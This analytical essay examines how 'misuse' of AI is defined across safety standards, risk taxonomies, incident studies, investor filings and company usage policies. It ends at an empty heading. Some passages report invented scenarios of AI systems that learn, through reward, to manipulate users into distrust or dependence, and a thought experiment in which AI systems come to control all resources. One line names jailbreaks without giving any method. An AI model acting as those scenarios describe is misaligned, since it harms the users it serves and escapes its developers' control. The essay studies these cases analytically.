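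The two industries treat deliberate misuse differently. A patient who knowingly reuses a single-use device remains the manufacturer's concern under ISO 14971, while a driver who uses a fake hand falls outside ISO 21448. The carmakers' rule is easier to defend when a trick takes effort and plainly defeats a safeguard. It is harder to defend if fake hands are cheap and thousands of drivers buy them, because a carmaker could then predict the trick as easily as a syringe maker can predict reuse. AI developers who borrow the phrase "foreseeable misuse" should specify which rule they mean.

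### Malfunction, integration harm, structural harm and negligence

A working product can hurt people without anyone misusing it. According to ISO's guidance on medical devices, a defibrillator gives patients an electric shock as part of its normal operation. So when a working system causes harm, misuse by the user is only one of several possible explanations.

A malfunction is the easiest to tell apart from misuse, because the system fails to do what its designers built it to do. Scott and Yampolskiy mention traffic cameras in New Orleans that issued speeding tickets to parked cars. But they also count Chinese censorship software as a failure of AI because many Western observers consider its effect harmful, even though they accept that this effect is exactly what was intended. This fits badly with their initial definition of failure as a system not performing its expected function. The software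 is better described as causing harm by design.

The Starbucks scheduling software is a clear case of integration harm: it worked but didn't suit its setting. Scott and Yampolskiy class it as a negligent failure that was trivially preventable. Both labels can be right, because "integration harm" describes how the harm came about and "negligent" describes what somebody should have foreseen.

Scott and Yampolskiy define a negligent failure, in a non-legal sense, as one that nobody foresaw but that somebody could, and perhaps should, have foreseen. One of their cases is an Uber car that wrongly dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm. The car had been made less inclined to brake for false alarms because reacting to too many of them made the ride jerky. Nobody at Uber wanted to hit a pedestrian, but the company could have foreseen that such a car might also fail to brake for a person. Users can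 be negligent too, for instance if they rely on an answer they could easily have checked. Calling negligence misuse makes it sound more deliberate than it is.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines structural harm as harm that would not have been prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safeguards. For example, thousands of websites might each publish harmless articles written by AI until readers can no longer tell which sources to trust, and closing one website would make no difference. The stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs sent the Dow Jones index down about 9%, is a less clear case because Scott and Yampolskiy attribute it partly to malicious trades.

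### Five cases

The table applies the four tests to five invented cases. "Misuse" means that the use would count as misuse under that test alone. In the last column, a use would count as misuse only if the developer could not reasonably have expected it.

| Case | Intent to harm | Breach of terms | Departure from declared purpose | Unforeseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scammer writes phishing emails with a general chatbot | Misuse | Misuse, if the policy forbids fraud | Unclear, because the chatbot is for almost anything | Not misuse |
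| A distressed teenager asks a chatbot about suicide | Not misuse, unless a wish to hurt oneself counts | Depends on the terms, such as an age limit | Probably not misuse, if the chatbot is a general assistant | Not misuse |
| A man buys an app that undresses photographs and uses it on a picture of a colleague | Misuse, if he means to humiliate her; less clear if he gives her no thought | Misuse only if the terms require her consent | Not misuse, if the company sells the app for this | Not misuse |
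| A driver stops watching the road under driver assistance | Not misuse | Misuse, if the terms require attention | Misuse, because the system is only meant to assist | Not misuse |
| A student has a chatbot do homework | Not misuse | Depends on the developer's policy | Probably not misuse | Not misuse |

None of the five cases is misuse under the unforeseeability test, because a competent developer would expect all of them. Under Google DeepMind's definition, only the phishing is misuse, because the user wants to do harm and the developer doesn't want it done. The man using the undressing app may also want to do harm, but his case doesn't qualify because the company that sold him the app doesn't object.

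Some of these disagreements are only about wording and don't change what anyone should do. With phishing, for example, everyone blames the scammer, and the developer should try to prevent it under either description. Google DeepMind's plan against misuse includes monitoring for attempts to reach dangerous capabilities and restricting the riskiest models to vetted users. A developer that followed ISO 14971 would probably consider similar measures because phishing is so predictable.

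The disagreement about homework is mostly about the word "misuse" too. The student may have broken the school's rules, but those aren't the developer's terms, and the school, not the developer, can mark the essay down or have students write the next one in class. A developer usually can't tell which essays are homework. The label would matter more if the concern were that students learn less, since the developer could respond by having the chatbot offer hints before answers.

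For the distressed teenager, the label can change who should act. If the company sees the conversation as a breach of its terms, the natural response is to enforce them by checking ages or closing the account. If the company sees it as foreseeable use, it has to decide how the chatbot should respond to someone who may be suicidal, and test whether it responds that way. An age limit may be a good idea in either case, but it does nothing for a distressed adult, and closing a teenager's account in the middle of a crisis could make things worse.

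A carmaker that regards a driver's inattention as a breach of the manual can print a sterner warning and leave enforcement to the police. If it regards inattention as foreseeable misuse, it has to consider changing the car, for example by adding a camera that checks where the driver is looking. It is fair to object that drivers are adults who agreed to watch the road, but that objection applies to their own injuries and not to those of pedestrians, who made no such agreement.

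With the undressing app, an intent test focuses on the man who bought it, while a purpose test focuses on the company. The man wronged his colleague, but saying only that he misused the app would be misleading, since it did what the company sold it to do.

A law can cover both a system's intended purpose and its foreseeable outcomes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, prohibits providers from selling a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits selling a system for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. This second prohibition could apply to a general image generator that isn't advertised for undressing people. A company that sells an app for making intimate images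 with consent should also provide a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent, so a line in the terms of use would presumably not be enough.

Deployers break the new rules only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images, so accidental generation doesn't count. For providers, the law in effect considers both purpose and foreseeability. Private users aren't deployers under the AI Act, so the man who digitally undressed his colleague in a photograph at home seems to fall outside this prohibition. Whether he is punished will depend on other laws, including criminal law.

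## How AI risk taxonomies classify harm from systems that work as designed

Designers of AI risk taxonomies usually want one heading for each harm, so they have to decide which fact about the harm matters most, whereas lawmakers can consider both a product's purpose and its foreseeable results. Nearly all taxonomies have one heading for attacks using AI and another for system failures. They differ more in how they classify harm from a working system that nobody used maliciously, such as the Starbucks schedules, and harm from a product built to hurt people, such as an app that makes fake nude images from photographs of people.

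### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019, the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that it was incomplete to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They wanted to add a "structural perspective" on how a technology shapes the environment in which everybody acts. Their questions, which a reader quotes in the comments on David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), include whether a technology makes it harder to tell an aggressor from a defender and whether it creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm. For example, two countries' surveillance systems could work perfectly and still make the countries trust each other less.

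The structural heading covers some harms from working systems, but it fits Starbucks's schedules poorly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrasted structure with "agency", and Starbucks was clearly an agent because it chose to use the scheduling software and could have changed it. With only these three headings, one would have to call the schedules an accident, although the software did what Starbucks wanted, or treat one company's decision as a condition of the labour market.

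More than 100 independent experts gave guidance on the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. As Inside Privacy summarises them, malicious use is the intentional use of AI to cause harm, malfunctions occur when systems fail or operate "outside intended parameters", and systemic risks are broader harms to society from widespread use.

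None of these definitions covers a system that stays within its intended parameters and harms one person who meant no harm. If many people suffer in the same way, the harm counts as a systemic risk. The man with the companion app would therefore be covered only once there were enough people like him, although nothing about his own case would have changed. That may be a sensible way for governments to set priorities, since they can't look into every unhappy user, but it is less useful for working out what went wrong in his case.

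It is also unclear what the term "malfunction" covers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* counts misleading information as an example of a malfunction. A chatbot that misleads people because it is bad at arithmetic has plainly malfunctioned, but this is harder to say of one that tells people flattering falsehoods because its training rewarded flattery.

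### Krueger's objection and the replies

The "x-risk" in Krueger's title is existential risk, such as the risk that AI causes human extinction. Krueger thinks most of this risk is structural, like climate change, and expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because much of the harm will fall on other people. He argues that calling a resulting disaster an accident would absolve people who should have known better, while calling it misuse would suggest that they set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. He thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He later clarified that he objects mainly to treating accident and misuse as a dichotomy, not to the words themselves.

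Several commenters denied that calling something an "accident" excuses anyone. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people speak of the Three Mile Island accident even though the presidential commission on the nuclear disaster assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah made the same point about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and added that "structural" sounds more like an excuse because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when competition and other incentives push them to be less careful. Olivier Coutu agreed with Krueger about the word, noting that people who work in road safety are abandoning "accident" because it seems to reduce blame.

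Evan Murphy suggested "recklessness" as a better word, but Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the risk had nothing to do with them.

The most useful reply came from the commenter zeshen, who argued that the categories help people choose remedies. Killing a colleague by mistaking a real gun for a prop is an accident, and better safety protocols could prevent another. School shootings are misuse and call for laws and security, while guns used in wars call for better international relations. Zeshen thought that blaming the nearest cause in any of these cases is often misleading. Krueger allowed that the split might help in very limited contexts, but he couldn't recall a written use that wasn't counterproductive.

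Zeshen seems right that a classification can sort remedies without assigning blame. A film crew should handle its props more carefully whether the fault lay with the actor or the armourer. But someone has to carry out the remedy, and a heading can draw attention to the wrong person. If a company classified the man's dependence on the companion app as misuse, it would probably consider warnings and account limits before it considered changing the training.

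Byrnes defended a narrower distinction, between an AI system that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted, but he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse make a bad dichotomy. He gave the example of a war in which both sides have advanced AI and all the humans die in the crossfire. Each country's generals wanted their AI to help win the war, and each AI worked toward that goal. Byrnes wouldn't call the result either an accident or misuse.

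Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) contains another case that is hard to classify. Grace starts with common definitions, under which a bad outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident if the people in power didn't want it but it happened through error. She then imagines Bob, who can save his struggling business by buying an AI system that plans business strategy, though he suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, as do many others, and the AI systems eventually devote all the universe's resources to a host of thriving twenty-first-century businesses.

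Bob chose this outcome knowingly, which sounds like misuse, but it satisfies the AI systems' strange values, which sounds like misalignment. The technology's makers, or legislators, may never have meant to leave such a decision to Bob, and in that respect it was an accident. Grace concludes that outcomes result from several parties' choices, so it may make no sense to ask whose values an outcome reflects.

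Bensinger's comments on Krueger's post suggest one way to avoid this problem by considering only what the developers intended. If someone tries to become a dictator using AI he can't control, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because what the would-be dictator wanted made no difference. By that rule, Bob's story is presumably an accident too. The rule gives a clear answer, but it ignores Bob, and nothing would have happened without his choice and those of people like him. Another solution is to classify one event under several headings. Neither solution settles whether Bob "wanted" the outcome. He wanted a successful business and was willing to accept the rest, and companies are often in the same position.

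### Harm that somebody expects but does not want

Critch and Russell's taxonomy has a heading for this. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms on the scale of a whole society by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology:

1. Is a unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating it? If not, the harm comes from "diffusion of responsibility".
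2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the technology to harm anyone? If not, the type is "willful indifference".

If the creators did intend harm, the type is criminal or state weaponization, depending on who they were.

Two of the paper's invented stories show why it matters whether a company knows about the harm. In one, a company releases an assistant that drafts emails and privately explains its suggestions. The assistant learns from positive feedback, which it receives each time a user sends a suggested message. Users send more of them when the explanations make them nervous about offending someone, so the assistant gradually teaches them to keep secrets and distrust each other. The company did not know this was happening,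 and the paper classifies the result as "worse than expected".

In the other story, which illustrates "willful indifference", X-corp automatically tests versions of its product to see which attracts more users. The system learns that the company grows faster when users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody can understand the testing system. In both stories, the software learned to do what the company rewarded, and nobody misused it.

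The companion app could move from one of these types to the other without any change to its code. If its developer didn't foresee that people would become dependent, the harm counts as "worse than expected." If the company then saw the dependence in its logs and carried on, the harm counts as "willful indifference." Harm to one lonely man would not qualify, because Critch and Russell count harms to individuals only when they are sufficiently widespread.

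The label "willful indifference" is harsher than the scheme's questions justify. A developer may expect criminals to abuse its model and spend heavily trying to stop them. Because it anticipates harm but doesn't intend it, a literal reading of the questions would put it in the same category as X-corp. Critch and Russell surely don't mean this, but none of the questions is about what the creators did to prevent the harm or what the user did.

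By contrast, one of the classifications in Slattery and colleagues' repository records whether a risk is intentional, which they define as "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". An outcome can therefore be intentional even if nobody wants it. Under this definition, X-corp would be harming its users intentionally, and a bus company that knows about its exhaust fumes would be polluting the air intentionally. The definition makes it hard for a company to excuse expected harm by citing its good intentions, but it also puts a company that tolerates a side effect in the same category as a murderer.

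Another part of the classification records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk. "Human" covers both the engineer who chose what to reward and the user who typed the prompt, so a coder can't use it to separate a developer's responsibility from a user's. Slattery and colleagues admit that the human-or-AI choice oversimplifies, because many risks arise from interactions between the two. They haven't tested whether people applying their taxonomies independently would classify new risks the same way. Of the risks in earlier taxonomies, they classified 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional, and the rest as unclear. These percentages count the risks researchers have written about and don't measure how often harm occurs.

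Hoffmann regards intention as a spectrum that runs from consequences nobody could have foreseen, through negligence and even "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm", to deliberate harm. Placing a case on this spectrum usually requires knowing how the developer and deployer made their decisions, and outsiders seldom do. Hoffmann therefore presumes in edge cases that the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

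Suppose a company expected some users to become dependent on its product, didn't want this, and sold it anyway without telling anyone. Critch and Russell would call this willful indifference if enough people suffered. Slattery and colleagues would call it intentional. Hoffmann would presume it unintentional unless evidence such as a leaked memo showed otherwise. The presumption is reasonable for a researcher who would otherwise have to guess, and it avoids accusing companies without proof. But it means Hoffmann's totals can't be used to argue that companies seldom know about the harm they cause.

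### Separating the product from its setting

Hoffmann derived a set of "harm mechanisms" from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database. These cases were not a random selection, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann checked the scheme on a random sample of 200. Of its six mechanisms, harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems are intentional, while AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm are unintentional.

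Harm by design differs from misuse in that the developer intends harm too, as with a weapon or a "nudify" app. Hoffmann also includes in this category accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search results to favour their own products. The shoppers presumably meant no harm, so a taxonomy that covered only malicious use would miss these cases.

Attacks are attempts to break into or trick an AI system, including "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Attacks are often a first step towards misuse. Hoffmann lists them separately because the system's security has failed, whereas somebody can misuse a system without defeating any safeguard.

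Hoffmann classifies cases where drivers stop watching the road under driver assistance as failures of human oversight, although a carmaker could point to its manual and call the drivers misusers. Hoffmann does so because people are bad at passively monitoring a machine for long periods. The US road safety regulator found that manufacturers' design choices were partly to blame for drivers' complacency. In many of the crashes it investigated, the system had handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact.

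The heading "integration harm" most clearly fits a system that works as designed. For example, the scheduling tool at Starbucks prioritized savings for the company over the staff's need for predictable hours and income. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks used the tool to cause hardship.

The other main example is ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound. Chicago's police department introduced it in 2016. A 2024 evaluation found that over the next six years it led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. It also found that officers took longer to set out for emergency calls, arrived later and were less likely to arrest anyone. This could happen even if every alert were correct, because officers investigating a gunshot can't answer another call. If many alerts were false, AI failure would also be part of the explanation.

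Hoffmann's scheme allows such combinations, so the counts for the six mechanisms don't add up to 200. Hoffmann takes the large number of AI failures in the sample (89) as a sign that organisations keep using AI for tasks it can't yet perform reliably. In 48 incidents, the reports didn't show whether the cause was misuse or harm by design.

Hoffmann suggests banning systems designed to cause unacceptable harm and limiting access to models that people could easily misuse. Neither measure would have helped the staff at Starbucks. For integration harm, Hoffmann recommends assessing a system's effects before introducing it and consulting the people it will affect.

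### How one deepfake can be misuse and intended use

Allmendinger and colleagues have published the codebook for their study of 9,001 incidents. If a man buys an app that makes clothed people in photographs appear nude and uses it on a picture of a coworker, a coder following the codebook first identifies the parties. The company that sells the app is the provider. The man acted for private ends, so the case counts as personal use and has no deployer.

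The coder then chooses the type of risk. The codebook assigns harm to "Malicious Actors & Misuse" if a person deliberately used AI to cause it. Incidents that target a specific victim go under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which explicitly includes "intimate deepfakes of individuals", so the coder files the case under misuse.

A later question is whether the harm arose within the provider's intended purpose or from misuse. The company presents the app as a way to undress people in photographs, and the man used it for that, so the answer has to be "within purpose". The finished record therefore lists the incident under the misuse domain and also as not resulting from misuse.

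This is confusing but not contradictory, because the domain depends on whether somebody set out to cause harm, while the purpose field depends on what the product was for. The opposite combination is also possible. If a driver falls asleep while using driver assistance that the carmaker sells only for use by attentive drivers, a coder could reasonably choose "overreliance and unsafe use" as the risk type and "misuse" for the purpose field.

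Allmendinger and colleagues placed 3,828 incidents in the misuse domain, but their paper gives no totals for the purpose field. Their released dataset has an answer for each incident, so a cross-count could show how many of the 3,828 involved products that people used as intended. Until someone reports that number, 3,828 can't be taken as the number of times people departed from a product's purpose. Two language models did most of the coding, and the paper reports how well they agreed on the risk type and several other labels but not on the purpose field, so it is hard to know how reliable those answers are.

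Other data suggest that the overlap could be large. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies reported incidents using Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. At one point it had 426 incidents in the domain for malicious actors, of which 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. According to the repository's *Incident overview*, the most common primary purpose of the systems involved in incidents is generating deepfake videos. But such tools can have innocent uses, such as making an actor look younger in a film, and these summaries don't show how many were built for abuse.

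The International AI Safety Report 2026 also files non-consensual intimate images under malicious use. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* quotes its warning that many of the tools for making harmful synthetic content cost little or nothing, "require no technical expertise, and can be used anonymously". These facts describe what developers offer, but the "malicious use" heading draws attention only to the people who use the tools.

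The table shows where three harms would probably go under each scheme.

| Scheme | Starbucks schedules | Dependence on the companion app | Image from an undressing app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | No clear place | Accident, or structure if widespread | Misuse |
| Critch and Russell (only if widespread) | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | Willful indifference or weaponization, depending on the creators' intent |
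| Slattery and colleagues | Inequality and employment quality | Overreliance and unsafe use | Malicious actors and misuse |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Outside its scope, as the software is not general-purpose AI | Systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Hoffmann | Integration harm | Mostly outside the study | Harm by design |

On a natural reading, no scheme classifies the Starbucks schedules or the companion app as misuse. The term applies mainly to the undressing app, and only Hoffmann's heading and those of Critch and Russell direct attention to the company that made it.

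### What companies disclose to investors

Allmendinger and colleagues also studied how companies report different kinds of harm in the risk disclosures they file with the US securities regulator. A company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For the 1,901 incidents where they could check, the researchers looked at whether the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident and whether it did so afterwards. In half of these incidents, the company never disclosed it.

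Companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of "system failures", a group that covers security weaknesses, false information and unreliable performance, and of 2% of "social system harms". The second group consists of damage to the information people share, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is because failures cost companies money, while harms to society seldom give one person a claim. They can't be sure because they observed the disclosures but not the costs.

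Even the 67% is a high estimate, because a vague sentence can count as disclosure. For example, the researchers matched a filing that warned "AI algorithms may be flawed" to an incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up. When they checked 94 incidents with disclosed risk types, one coder judged that 43 matched only a general statement like this.

In 42% of the fraud cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. In most of the fraud cases, a user or third party had misused the system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. At first, this seems to support the idea that companies leave out harms they can blame on users. Allmendinger and colleagues had expected fraud to matter more to investors, and they note that the victims bear the loss and that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

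Companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of matched fraud incidents, compared with 50% of all matched incidents. The share was 97% for disinformation and surveillance, which belong to the same misuse domain as fraud. Whether anyone can make the company pay seems to explain these differences better than whether the harm counts as misuse.

The filings also contain little information about most misuse, because the researchers could match only a small share of the 3,828 misuse incidents to filings. The records for 1,706 of the incidents named no developer or deployer. The matched cases are unusual at least in that somebody knew whose system was involved.

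Companies also failed to disclose the risk of overreliance and unsafe use, the category that fits the companion app, in more than half of the matched cases. Tesla's filings discuss the risks of its driver assistance, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely leave out those of their chatbots. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but as a private company it had no such filings to compare.

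## What usage policies forbid and what the products are used for

Usage policies cover many of the harms that companies leave out of their investor filings, but mostly by prohibiting conduct by other people. OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs its Claude models, took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years older.

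Meta has separate policies for several products. The table below includes its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which applies to models that other organisations can download and run themselves. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, is the company behind the chatbot Grok. Its rules are in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective since August, and its consumer terms, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in October.

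| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) | SpaceXSI | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | No promoting or facilitating it | No promoting, facilitating or glamorising it, or asking for methods | No content that facilitates it | No promoting or facilitating it | No critically harming human life, including one's own | Users and deployers |
| Sexual images of real people | No non-consensual intimate content | No non-consensual intimate images, or tools for making them | No content that facilitates non-consensual intimate images | No specific rule, but no sexual exploitation or unauthorised impersonation | No "nudifying" or pornographic depiction | Users and deployers |
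| Emotional reliance or companionship | No rule against it, but no exploiting people's vulnerabilities | No rule against it, but chatbots must disclose that they are AI | No rule | No rule | No rule | Related rules bind mainly deployers |
| Medical and legal advice | No offering others tools for tailored advice without a licensed professional | A qualified person must review it, and the recipient must know AI was involved | No deceptive claims of expertise | No unlicensed practice | No high-stakes automated decisions | Mainly deployers and professionals |
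| Age limits | No minimum in the policy, but no exposing minors to harmful content | Minimum left to the terms of service, with extra rules for products serving minors | No minimum in the policy | Age checks where the law requires them | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Minimum ages bind users, and the other rules mainly deployers |
| Surveillance | No unauthorised profiling or face databases | No tracking people without consent, and no predictive policing | No tracking people without consent | No espionage or unlawful collection of sensitive data | No espionage or stalking | Users and deployers, including governments without an exception |
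| Weapons | No developing, buying or using them | No designing them or running targeting software | No rule that names them | No military uses or weapons development | No biological, chemical or mass-destruction weapons | Users and deployers, including governments without an exception |

### Who has to obey

None of the prohibitions in the table binds the developer. Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits inputs, including companies that build Claude into a product and the people who use that product. Under Meta's August 2026 terms for businesses that build on its models, archived by ConductAtlas, a deployer must require its users to comply and is responsible if they don't.

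SpaceXSI's consumer terms go furthest in making users responsible. Grok's users accept responsibility under these terms for what it produces for them and for any action it takes on their behalf. As far as the law allows, they also agree to cover the company's losses and legal costs if somebody brings a claim over their use.

Developers make some promises in these documents. OpenAI commits to building age-appropriate safeguards, and SpaceXSI describes measures to limit undesirable outputs. A user who breaks a rule can lose their account, but the documents set no penalty for a developer whose safeguards fail.

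Developers usually keep the rules for their own systems separate from their usage policies, and the public may never see them. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots had allowed "sensual" conversations with children. A child could have had such a conversation without breaking any published rule. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* reports that a Meta spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and said Meta had removed them.

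The row on emotional reliance has the fewest entries. None of the five companies forbids people to turn to a chatbot for companionship or comfort, so the invented companion app has a stricter clause than any of them. A man who spent five hours a day talking to ChatGPT would probably be within OpenAI's usage policy. If he were harmed, OpenAI would have to cite something other than those hours of conversation as misuse.

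Character.AI offers companions in the form of invented characters that users chat with. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, describes Character.AI's companions as "designed to create emotional bonds" and finds that they lack effective guardrails. In community guidelines quoted by ConductAtlas, the company asks users to "be mindful" when they discuss self-harm or suicide and forbids promoting or encouraging either. Its terms of May 2026, also in ConductAtlas, bar children under 13 from signing up, or under 16 in the UK and the European Economic Area.

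Those terms rely on children telling the truth about their age, so a twelve-year-old who enters a false birth date is in breach. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18, partly because regulators had asked what teenagers might encounter. The ban still depends on working out who is under 18, but that is now the company's job.

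### When the person at risk is the one breaking the rule

The self-harm rules seem to be aimed at two quite different people. One runs a forum that encourages suicide and wants a chatbot to write for it. The other is thinking about suicide and asks how to do it. Anthropic gives "soliciting methods" as an example of what it prohibits, so both would break its policy.

Presumably no one at Anthropic wants to punish the second person, and suspending the account would probably help nobody. The rule makes much more sense as a statement of what Claude should not provide. But it is worded as a rule for users, which matters if a company later cites a similar rule in court, as OpenAI has done.

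Rules that address the same concern can apply to different people, as OpenAI's policies on medical advice show. Its October 2025 policy ruled out "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement, as quoted by Practice Source. It was unclear whether someone who asked ChatGPT about their own rash was breaking this rule. The 2026 version is clearer because it forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice. This covers a company selling an unsupervised diagnosis app, but not the person asking about a rash.

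Meta's terms for its own assistant prohibited users from soliciting medical, financial or legal advice, according to *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, an article in The Ledger, a newsletter that follows such documents. A user who asked the assistant whether to see a doctor about a cough was arguably in breach. The article reports that Meta had just dropped "psychological" from the list.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a diagnosis or treatment recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. This rule suits a clinic well, but someone at home who pastes test results into Claude has no such reviewer. The listed exemptions cover only general information and explanations of what a professional has already told the person. Read literally, the policy forbids this use, though it is more natural to read the rule as applying to people who advise others. Anthropic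 could remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the policy.

### How common the risky uses are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be around 1.2 million people in each group. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the numbers substantially.

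Not all of these people were breaking the rules. Telling ChatGPT about a plan to kill oneself is different from asking for help carrying it out, and OpenAI has no rule against attachment. But the figures show that OpenAI expects these conversations every week, so it would be difficult to call any of them unforeseeable.

The best evidence on ordinary use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI. They used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages from adults on consumer plans, so no researcher had to read them. About 1.9% of the messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role-play. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7%, and tutoring or teaching about 10%.

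Companionship accounts for only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, but people were sending roughly 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share is more than 300 million messages a week. The tutoring figure doesn't measure how often people break OpenAI's rule against "academic dishonesty".

OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users who showed strong signs of attachment to ChatGPT, while the 1.9% is the share of messages about a whole area of life. Someone can write to ChatGPT about a divorce every evening without becoming attached to it. Neither figure is much use for judging Character.AI, because people go there for the characters.

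Numbers this large also limit what a company can achieve by enforcing rules against individuals. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else. It would correctly flag about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million, so only about one in eight of those flagged would be at risk. Closing all those accounts would be absurd, but showing everyone flagged a helpline number would be a minor nuisance to most and might save some of those at risk.

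### A ban can also be an instruction to engineers

Developers use their lists of forbidden uses to decide how to build their models, so a ban on a common use may do more than protect the developer. But if millions of people predictably do something and the developer forbids it without changing the product, the developer has arranged for them to be at fault.

Kevin Klyman reported in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) that many developers said publicly that they used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer, to make policy-violating outputs less likely. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 listed the risks this training was meant to reduce, including terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. The list corresponded to the prohibitions in the model's licence.

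Engineers can use a rule against malware, for example, to define a category of requests the model should refuse. They can collect such requests, train the model to refuse them, add a separate filter that checks its replies, and then count how often it still complies. If the count is high, they have used the rule that forbids users from asking for malware to find a fault in the product.

Klyman's research also found that outsiders could learn little about enforcement. In a Stanford post on the study, he cited a 2023 review of ten leading developers. All ten published what they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced their rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

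Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page says that automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of "misuse". Users receive a notice once Google confirms a violation, and they can appeal if Google restricts their account. Google's examples of misuse are all things that a user attempts. When an attempt succeeds, the model or a filter has also let it through, but the page doesn't address this.

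Anthropic better separates blocked outputs from policy violations. It tells users that when its safeguards block an output, the block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A filter can block the answer to a nurse's question about fatal doses without anyone accusing the nurse of a violation.

A developer can also change the product without forbidding anything. With its October 2025 estimates, OpenAI reported that it had trained ChatGPT to respond better to emotional reliance, for instance by encouraging people to keep up their relationships with others. In automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the new model behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous one. OpenAI wrote the tests and chose the standard, so the result doesn't show that users became less dependent. But the example shows that a company can treat reliance as a problem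 with its model's behaviour rather than the user's.

A ban on a common use is easier to judge if we know what the company did to the product after writing the ban. If it added training and filters and published failure rates, the ban is probably a real attempt at prevention. If it only wrote the rule, and earns money each time somebody breaks it, the rule is better evidence of the company's legal caution than of what the product is designed to do.

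### Apps that forbid what they sell

"Nudify" apps are the plainest case of this. Some of these services have terms that forbid customers to upload anybody's picture without consent.

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 popular nudify websites. People had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to his office. One site was advertised as a way for a man to get a woman's nudes without wasting time taking her on dates.

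That advertisement makes a consent clause hard to take seriously, because a woman who agreed to be seen naked could give the man a photograph, and he would hardly need the site. Some uses are consensual, such as a couple altering pictures of each other for fun. An operator that wanted only those customers could ask the person in the picture to confirm consent by video, but that would cost money and turn away most of the customers the site had advertised for.

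Nearly every customer of such a site misuses it if misuse means breaching the terms, but hardly any do if the advertising determines the site's purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI disregard an exclusion that the provider's own promotion contradicts, and that approach seems right here too.

Nudify apps also depend on companies whose policies prohibit them. Anthropic forbids tools designed to make non-consensual intimate images, and Meta (2026) forbids developers of apps for its AI glasses from facilitating such images. A rule like this is useful to a company that supplies nudify apps with a model or advertising space, because cutting off one customer can stop thousands of images.

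### The Grok images

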